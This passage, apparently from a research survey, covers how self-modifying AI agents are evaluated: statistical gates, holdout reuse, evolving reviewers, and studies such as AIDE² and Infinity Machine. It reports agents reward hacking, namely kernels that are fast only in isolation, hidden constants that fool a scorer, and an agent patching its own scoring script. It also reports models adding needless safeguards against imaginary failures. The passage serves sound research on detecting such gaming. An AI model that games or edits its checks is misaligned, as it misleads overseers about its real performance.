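So far we have assumed that the gate measures its score exactly. But a real benchmark is a sample of the tasks that matter, and the agent's success on the sample can differ from its success on all of them. This difference can grow as the gate reuses the same sample, even if the agent never sees the questions.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 items, drawn independently from the tasks the designers care about, and the agent passes or fails each one. If the candidate is fixed before the items are drawn, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that its test score differs from its true pass rate by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2 × 1,000 × ε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives ε = 0.043, so with 95% confidence the score is within about 4 percentage points of the true pass rate.

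The agent chooses later candidates after learning which earlier edits passed. An edit that makes no difference on average may happen to suit a few of the 1,000 items. If the gate accepts it, the agent builds on it, and over many rounds the harness can come to fit those particular items.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to limit this error by counting the possible histories of feedback. After k answers of "accept" or "reject", there are at most 2ᵏ histories. If the agent learns nothing else about the test, each history leads to one next candidate, so the candidate must come from a set of at most 2ᵏ that does not depend on which items were drawn. A union bound divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which gives

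ε = √((ln 40 + k × ln 2) / 2,000).

The possible error is about 4 points with no feedback, 9 points after 20 one-bit answers and 19 points after 100. Exact scores reveal more, because a 1,000-item test has 1,001 possible scores. By the same calculation, the possible error after 20 exact scores would be 27 points. This is a reason to give the agent only one bit per round, as SEAL does.

These figures are upper limits, and an agent that makes no use of the feedback will stay well below them. They hold only if the test items are independent and representative, any random choices the agent makes are unrelated to the items, and nothing else about the test leaks. They cover only sampling error, not faults in the scorer.

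A larger test reduces the sampling error, but the test has to grow with the amount of feedback. Keeping the error at 4 points after 100 answers would take nearly 20,000 items. Limiting the number of acceptances lowers the limit on the error without a larger test. If the system allows at most 100 answers and stops after the fifth acceptance, there are about 79 million possible histories instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the limit on the error falls from 19 points to 10. This works because a long list of answers reveals little when nearly all of them are the same. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a method called SparseValidate.

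Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average result on data the analyst can see with its average on a hidden set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, Thresholdout returns the hidden-set average with random noise added, so the answer depends very little on any single hidden item. For a self-modifying agent, the visible data would be the visible tests. A real improvement that does about equally well on both sets would use up little of the hidden test's reliability, whereas a lookup table would produce a large gap.

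Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but only while the number of large gaps stays within a limit that grows with the square of the set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit as the method's main restriction. An agent that keeps proposing shortcuts would reach the limit, and the test could then no longer be used for honest edits either.

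*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. The Ladder method shows an entrant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays, so entrants can't exploit small differences due to luck. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when each submission depends on earlier feedback, and tested the method on real entries from the competition site Kaggle.

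A participant can get more feedback by using many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs is roughly proportional to the number of accounts and to 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. An archive of agents could have the same problem if each branch had its own previous best. Ten branches would need about ten times as many test items as one, and halving the permitted error would multiply the number by eight.

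### Stronger evidence for each edit

Another approach is to set a limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad edit and divide it among all the decisions. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test of whether the candidate beats the current version. The tests share an error budget δ, and the kth test may use

αₖ = δ / (k × (k + 1)).

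With a total error budget of 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting an edit, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These chances add up to less than 5% however many tests are run. The chance of ever accepting an edit that fails to improve the score is therefore below 5%, provided each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

One of their tests works like a bet. On each sampled task, let X be 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the current version succeeds, and 0 if they do equally well. The gate starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1 + λX after each task, where λ is a fraction set in advance, and accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check after every task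 without invalidating the test. With λ = 0.5, if there are no tasks that only the current version solves, the gate accepts the candidate after ten tasks that only the candidate solves on the first attempt, and after 19 on the tenth.

Confirming small gains takes a lot of data. According to a formula in the paper for a simpler test, about 8,100 paired results are enough to give an 80% chance of accepting a real gain of 5 points on the first attempt. By the hundredth attempt, that number rises to about 18,200. For a gain of 1 point, both numbers are 25 times as large. More efficient tests would need less data, but a benchmark with 50 software bugs is far too small to confirm small improvements this way.

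Wu and colleagues tested their statistical gate on a small numerical problem, choosing how finely to divide an interval when estimating integrals. Over 40 rounds, a gate that relied on eight quick comparisons accepted at least one non-improving edit in 76.5% of runs. The statistical gate accepted none in 2,000 runs and reached a slightly higher final success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but it used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a fixed 5% error level did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the experiment shows the value of confirming results but not of sharing an error budget across rounds.

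In simulations where many edits had no effect, the shared budget cut the percentage of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of edits that didn't change the score. It also blocked useful edits. When even the larger real improvements were only moderate, the gate accepted about 0.3 useful edits per run under the shared budget, compared with 1.3 under the fixed 5% test, and final performance was much lower. Neutral edits may do harm that the score doesn't measure, but otherwise this is a poor trade-off.

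In a very short test with a real learning system, a program trained an image classifier, proposed new learning rates, and submitted the best resulting model for confirmation on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The gate accepted the first candidate, which gained 11.9 points. It rejected the second, which had gained 0.4 points on the data used to choose it but nothing on the confirmation images. The latest version of the paper no longer counts several earlier learning results as certified, because the published bounds did not support them.

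Demanding ever stronger evidence can also eventually stop the gate from accepting edits. In a simple model where each attempt may use only a limited number of results, Wu and colleagues prove that the gate accepts only finitely many edits, even if the agent runs forever and keeps finding real improvements. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the gate accepts its last edit. Allowing more evidence for later attempts can avoid this limit, but the amount needed keeps growing.

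The guarantee also assumes that the agent cannot change the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the budget, and it applies only to the chosen score. An edit that exploits a bug in the scorer can produce a large and consistent gain, so it may pass more easily than a real improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses the same kind of gate for an agent that proposes changes to its own step limit and strategy instructions. The paper does not prove that this combination is safe, because the agent might learn to exploit whatever error the tests allow, and each accepted edit changes the conditions under which the gate tests the next one.

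### Replacing the evaluator at intervals

An agent can exploit the same weaknesses in a fixed evaluator every round. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge.

The system searches an archive of agents, much as the DGM does. It divides the search into periods called epochs and uses one frozen evaluator in each, so that scores within an epoch are comparable. The search also produces new evaluators. At the end of an epoch, the system compares them with the current one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, which the paper calls the anchor. For a program that reviews scientific papers, the anchor is a set of real papers with their accept or reject decisions. If a new evaluator does better, it replaces the current one, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise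 an agent that had scored well under the old evaluator would keep its advantage, like the unsafe programs that survived because of their stored scores in the rollback experiments.

Iacob and colleagues compared this with a similar search that kept its evaluator fixed. The clearest case for replacing the evaluator came from paper writing, which has no benchmark of its own. By the end of one run, a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, although only half of the real papers in the data had been accepted. When the system could replace its reviewers, they became more accurate on real papers but still accepted about 90% of the agent's, so replacement did not stop the agent from learning what its current reviewer would accept.

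In the main experiment, a panel of four model reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by the new system's writer and 21.8% of those by the fixed-evaluator system's writer, at about the same search cost. One reviewer came from the new system itself, but the advantage remains when it is excluded (42% versus 26%). However, no human expert judged the papers, and model reviewers may share weaknesses that the writer had learned to exploit.

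On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the new system passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the fixed-evaluator system passed 21 (75.0%). The coding agents also had real tests to guide them, and the evolving evaluator was an extra code reviewer. That reviewer may not have contributed much, because the search produced its best coding agent while it was still using early reviewers, which accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues say these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The improvement may have come from edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared, or from chance.

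### What anchors a changing evaluator

If each evaluator were chosen because the current agents or evaluators approved of it, the system could drift towards easier standards. The anchor prevents this as long as good judgement on its examples carries over to the agents' own work. It carried over only partly on DeepSWE. The last code reviewer had by far the best anchor score and accepted 21% of failing patches, far fewer than earlier reviewers did, but it also accepted only 35% of passing patches.

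Like any hidden test, the anchor can become less reliable with repeated use. With 100 papers, the measured accuracy of a reviewer fixed in advance could be off by about 14 points at 95% confidence, and choosing the best of many reviewers on the same papers adds to the error. The design slows this decline because the agent that edits the code never sees results from the anchor used for selection, and because evaluator changes become less frequent as the search goes on, with each checkpoint coming after twice as many evaluations as the last. But the system still uses those results to decide which versions to build on, so the lineage can gradually fit the anchor.

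An anchor made of human work may also miss faults that only machine-written work has. The fixed-evaluator system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI-written papers at similar rates. It judged 80% of real papers correctly, compared with 88% for the fixed-evaluator system's best reviewer. But nobody had checked whether the collected papers were bad, and if some were good, reviewers got credit for wrongly rejecting them. Similar acceptance rates are also fair only if the human and AI-written papers are of similar quality.

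Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets the evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits them to the kinds of judgement it contains. Designers could address both problems by having people grade a fresh sample of the agents' work before each change of evaluator. The new examples would replace overused ones and test the evaluator on the work it has to judge. Because the checkpoints grow further apart, this would take far less human time than reviewing every edit.

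## When measured gains are real, and when shortcuts decline

The strongest evidence that self-improvement doesn't have to lead to shortcuts comes from AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, later versions of an agent did better on tasks the self-improvement loop had never used and did less reward hacking than the first version.

### Two loops with separate scores

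AIDE² has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program by proposing changes, seeing a public score for each, and finally submitting one solution. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers the agent's model calls and the cost of running its programs. The system scores the submitted solution on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

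In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then edits the best version so far. The edited version replaces the previous best only if its grade is higher. Overfitting to the public score therefore doesn't help a research agent, because only the private score determines whether it is kept. The fixed budget also prevents it from raising its grade by using more computing.

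In the main run, the second agent was one Weco's engineers had developed over two years. It stayed the same throughout, so the improved versions did not write the edits to their successors. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites, and the gate accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

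The private grade changed many decisions. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the gate rejected had beaten the current version on the public score, so a gate that used only that score would have accepted them. But the outer loop still chose the best of many noisy grades, so some of the seven accepted gains may have been luck. They averaged about 0.011, and the researchers consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs.

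### Results on outside benchmarks

To check for such luck, the researchers tested three versions on four benchmarks that had not been used in selection. These were ALE-Bench; MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions; FML-Bench, in which the agent improves research code; and WeatherBench 2, in which it improves a physics-based forecasting model.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
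|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The final version beat the initial one on all four. It clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but its lead on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error. The weather result is the most surprising because the selection tasks included nothing like it, though it comes from a single task. Both later versions found the same kind of improvement in all three runs, whereas the other two agents each found a comparable one at most once.

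Most of the improvement came by version 47. The gate accepted two more rewrites, but they clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

Some of the gain came from fixing an obvious weakness. The initial version put its whole history into every prompt, and some of its runs ended early because the prompt outgrew the model's context. The final version used short summaries, which made its prompts up to 50 times smaller by the end of a run and left more of the budget for trying ideas. This is a real improvement, but a loop that starts from a better agent might not gain as much.

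The new harness also helped models that the loop had not used. On ALE-Bench, it raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as well as Gemini 3 Flash, the model used for selection. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5's gain was within the margin of error.

The researchers also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, which they call the ignition test. They ran version 47 and the human-built agent in the outer loop three times each, and in every run the agent edited the same starting agent for 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion. AIDE² is therefore good evidence that the agent really improved, but not that its improvements speed up later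 ones.

### Why reward hacking fell

The reward-hacking test used GPU kernels, which were not among the selection tasks, and a measure adapted from the group's earlier kernel study. Each of the 38 cases paired a kernel with a training program that uses it. A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but either kept less than half of that speedup in training or crashed there.

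The rate was 55% (about 21 of 38 cases) for the initial version, 39% (about 15) for version 47, 32% (about 12) for the final version and 39% (about 15) for the human-built agent. If the cases were independent, a difference as large as the one between the initial and final versions would arise by chance about one time in twenty. They are not fully independent, because the same kernel can appear with more than one training program. The final version's lead over the human-built agent is only about three cases, which could easily be chance.

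The rate could also fall because the agent sped up fewer kernels. A kernel that is no faster in isolation never counts as a hack, so such an agent would look more honest. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare how many kernels each version made faster in real training.

If the fall is real, the private grade is a likely cause, since it favoured agents whose solutions held up on unseen data. An agent used to writing such solutions might do the same for kernels. But the final version also had a simpler safeguard, a standing reminder that a hidden test would score its solutions and that it should prefer robust approaches. Another new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice.

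The researchers do not know which rewrites caused the fall. They could test the reminder's effect by removing it from the final version and repeating the kernel test. If the rate went back up, the fall would be due to one sentence in a prompt, which a later rewrite could delete without lowering the grade on the selection tasks.

### Repair or tampering?

The final version also changed how one of its own tasks was scored. The task's private scoring script crashed on all of its test cases if any single case failed. The agent added a patch so that a failure affected only the case that caused it. The paper presents this as repairing a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

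The crash lowered the agent's grade, so the gate would have favoured the patch whatever the motive. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect its private evaluation, which separating the two scores was supposed to prevent.

Suppose a solution gets nine of ten cases right. The old script crashes and gives it 0, and the patched script gives it 0.9. If the task's score is meant to be the average over the cases, 0.9 is correct and the patch is a repair, but if every case must pass, 0 was correct and the patch is tampering. The code is the same either way, so a reviewer needs a written scoring rule that the agent cannot edit. The agent's explanation is not enough. It called the patch "a narrow, low-risk intervention", but the edit that removed the DGM's markers also came with a harmless-sounding comment.

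The reviewer can then run both scripts on solutions with known results. A repair should leave the score unchanged wherever the old script worked, and a failed case should still count as failed. Earlier versions also need new scores, as they do after any change of evaluator.

Even genuine fixes to scoring faults can bias a score, because a loop that selects for higher scores tends to keep only the fixes that raise them. It is safer for the agent to report these faults and for a person to fix them.

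### Good results from an unchanged agent

A system that can modify itself may produce impressive work without having improved itself. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent that searches for solutions to research problems and can also propose edits to its own prompts, tools and memory. In six days, for about $180 in model usage, it improved on the published results for four open problems in quantum information. One result was a shallower circuit for preparing a state used in quantum error correction. Programs that the agent had not written checked all four results.

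Ganesan classified 104 runs by comparing each solution with the one it started from. 39 scored better, 58 scored the same, two scored worse, and five produced no valid solution. Eight of the 39 improvements came wholly or partly from flaws in a scorer that Ganesan later fixed. Three of the eight were outright gaming. In one problem, the aim was to build the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. After two and a half minutes, an agent reported a network with a single parameter. The agent had turned four other parameters into constants in the program, which the scorer did not count.

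All the discoveries came from the original harness. Only one edit the system derived from its own experience reached the gate. It added four lessons from earlier runs, such as not repeating failed searches. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the development tasks and stayed at 1.000, the maximum, on the held-out tasks. But the cost was 2.02 times as high, above the limit of 1.5, so the gate rejected the edit. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. Several results depended on changes Ganesan made to the harness by hand.

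Reading the agents' notes was an easy way to catch gaming. In two of the four incidents Ganesan reports, an agent had described the loophole in its own report before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Agents also reported faults in the files they received, such as a checking program that crashed, instead of exploiting them.

Other scoring errors were plain mistakes, not gaming. In a later, fully autonomous run, one agent had to write a scorer for sorting networks, where fewer comparisons are better, and it reversed the two ends of the scale. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179, which no agent found, would have scored 0.364. The system's checks all missed the error because they tested whether the scorer recognised valid networks, not whether it gave better ones a higher score.

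### Gains from extra attempts

A loop that rewrites a harness, often called harness evolution, runs each task many times, and the extra attempts can raise a score even if the harness is no better. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared harness evolution with simple repeated attempts, using five runs per task for each, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows averages for three models.

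| Method | Tasks solved without tests to guide it | Tasks solved with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Choosing among five attempts with the starting harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt with the evolved harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The comparison with tests overstates repeated sampling's lead, because repeated sampling used the tests to pick a successful attempt at each task. If a task also counts as solved when any of harness evolution's five attempts succeeded, harness evolution scores 79.0%, still below repeated sampling's 82.0%. The rewriting therefore added nothing to what five ordinary attempts could achieve.

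In another experiment, the researchers evolved the harness on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, which they attributed to severe overfitting. But in the main comparison, the evolved harness had gained only about two points on the same tasks it evolved on, so the search may not have found much that was useful.

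Harness edits helped much more in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, letting the agent rewrite its harness as it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing screens and marking routes. In a second set of long games, with a 12-hour limit, the gains were 13% and 9%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback. But the agents adapted their harnesses to one game at a time, so the results do not show that an evolved harness would help in a new game.

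An equal-compute comparison can also confirm a gain. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the starting harness solved two of 40 held-out software bugs, and it still solved only two when the best of three attempts was chosen. The harness that passed their gate solved 16 and processed less than half as much text per task as the starting harness did in a single attempt, so extra computing cannot explain its gain. A rewrite with no gate solved 17 but processed almost ten times as much text as the gated version. When the researchers moved both harnesses to a stronger model, the gated one solved 15 bugs and the ungated one 12. These differences in bugs solved are small for 40 tasks, although the difference in text processed is large.

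Reusing the same tasks can create an apparent gain at any budget. In an experiment in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), an agent used the same 20 questions both to propose edits and to decide which to keep. Its score on those questions rose by 24 points on average, but its score on 100 test questions did not rise as much. *RRSI* (2026) limited both the edits a system could propose and the ones it could keep. The resulting harnesses did better on held-out tasks than those from unconstrained search and cost less to run.

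Harness evolution does not always overfit. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the final harness improved results on both the development tasks and a held-out set in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with the budget and evaluator fixed. The largest gain was by the model GLM-5, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The gate also used the held-out set to block edits that made results worse, so those scores may be slightly too high, but lucky selection cannot explain a gain of 40 points.

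### Which model benefits

Testing a harness with a second model shows whether its edits suit only the model used in the loop. The result can be hard to interpret because models differ in how well they use a harness. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the model that writes the edits from the model that works with them. The edits changed prompts, memories and skills (written procedures the agent can load when needed).

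The choice of model to write the edits made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst of seven editors differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. The small Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. This is a reason to doubt that an agent will get much better at improving itself as it gets better at its tasks, at least for this kind of edit, and it is consistent with the inconclusive ignition test.

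The choice of working model mattered far more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, Opus 4.6 up to 2.6 and the weaker Qwen3-32B up to 4.4. Opus already solved most of the tasks it could. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, but on another benchmark it loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When it loaded one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time.

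A convincing transfer test changes both the model and the tasks, because changing only the model can't reliably separate real improvements from shortcuts. A real improvement may produce only a small gain if the new model is already near its limit or ignores the edit. A large gain can still come from a shortcut, such as a lookup table of expected outputs, which would help every model on the tasks it covers. The same doubt applies to the DGM's transfer results on SWE-bench.

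### Fixes for failures that never happened

Some edits neither raise the score nor improve the agent. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of a simple board game in which every move was legal. The models could add safeguards to the harness, including one against breaking a rule that did not exist in the game. The right decision was to leave that safeguard out.

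When the logs contained no noticeable pattern, none of 60 runs added it. When a few games happened to include a repeated square, 15 of 60 did. The models wrote that repeated moves probably broke a rule, as they can in some real board games. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. The problem disappeared when the researchers either removed an instruction line describing the games as failures or stated that the list of rules was complete.

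The useless safeguard was harder to keep out of a loop. When the gate accepted any edit that did not lower the score, the safeguard was present in one of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. A gate that required a higher score still let it through twice, because a model had proposed it together with real fixes. A gate that accepted a fix only if the model could point to a failure that had actually happened kept the useless safeguard out of all 60 runs and accepted the real fixes in every one.

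The researchers say this is not reward hacking, because the safeguard could not raise the score. It also did no damage in their small game. In a working agent, however, useless checks take time and make the harness harder to review. They can also make a loop look more productive than it is when people judge it by the number of accepted edits.

### How to check a gain

Suppose a coding agent's score on its selection tasks rises from 50% to 62% after a series of edits to its harness. These checks can show how much of the 12-point gain is real:

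1. **Use unseen tasks.** Freeze both versions and run them on tasks that played no part in proposing or choosing edits. If the old version solves 50% and the new one 57%, five of the 12 points came from luck or from fitting the selection tasks.
2. **Match the compute.** If the new version uses twice as much computing per task, let the old one make two attempts and choose between them without seeing the hidden answers. If it now solves 54%, extra computing can explain four of the remaining seven points. The other three are the best estimate of what the new harness adds.
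3. **Repeat the runs.** With one attempt per task and independent results, it would take about 2,100 tasks to measure a three-point difference to within three points at 95% confidence. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number. Repeating the whole search answers a different question, namely whether the loop finds improvements reliably or got lucky once.
4. **Change the model.** Run both harnesses with another model on the unseen tasks, and check that it loads and follows the new material. A gain here suggests that the edits are useful beyond the original model.
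5. **Read the edits and switch them off one at a time.** This can reveal a lookup table, a change to the scoring or a safeguard against an imaginary failure. Switching off edits in groups as well helps when two of them do the same job.

The unseen tasks should also include some that test skills the loop was not meant to improve. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent whose goal was to improve its factual knowledge raised its score on a quiz of short facts from 82% to 88%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell to 53%.

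All five checks can miss a fault in the scorer. The same scorer would have overrated the single-parameter network on any new set of additions, with any budget. Before a search starts, designers can score a few solutions whose quality they already know and check that the better ones rank higher, which would have exposed the reversed scale for sorting networks. After the search, they can measure the winner in a different way, as Weco's researchers did when they put the kernels into real training programs.

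A self-modifying agent can also make its own measurements more careful. In *BOXBOX* (2026), a system that makes programs run faster, one edit to the harness added an instruction to alternate between running the old and new programs whenever an apparent speedup was close to the noise. If the machine slows down halfway through the test, both programs are then affected, so the agent is less likely to mistake the change in the machine's speed for an improvement in the program.
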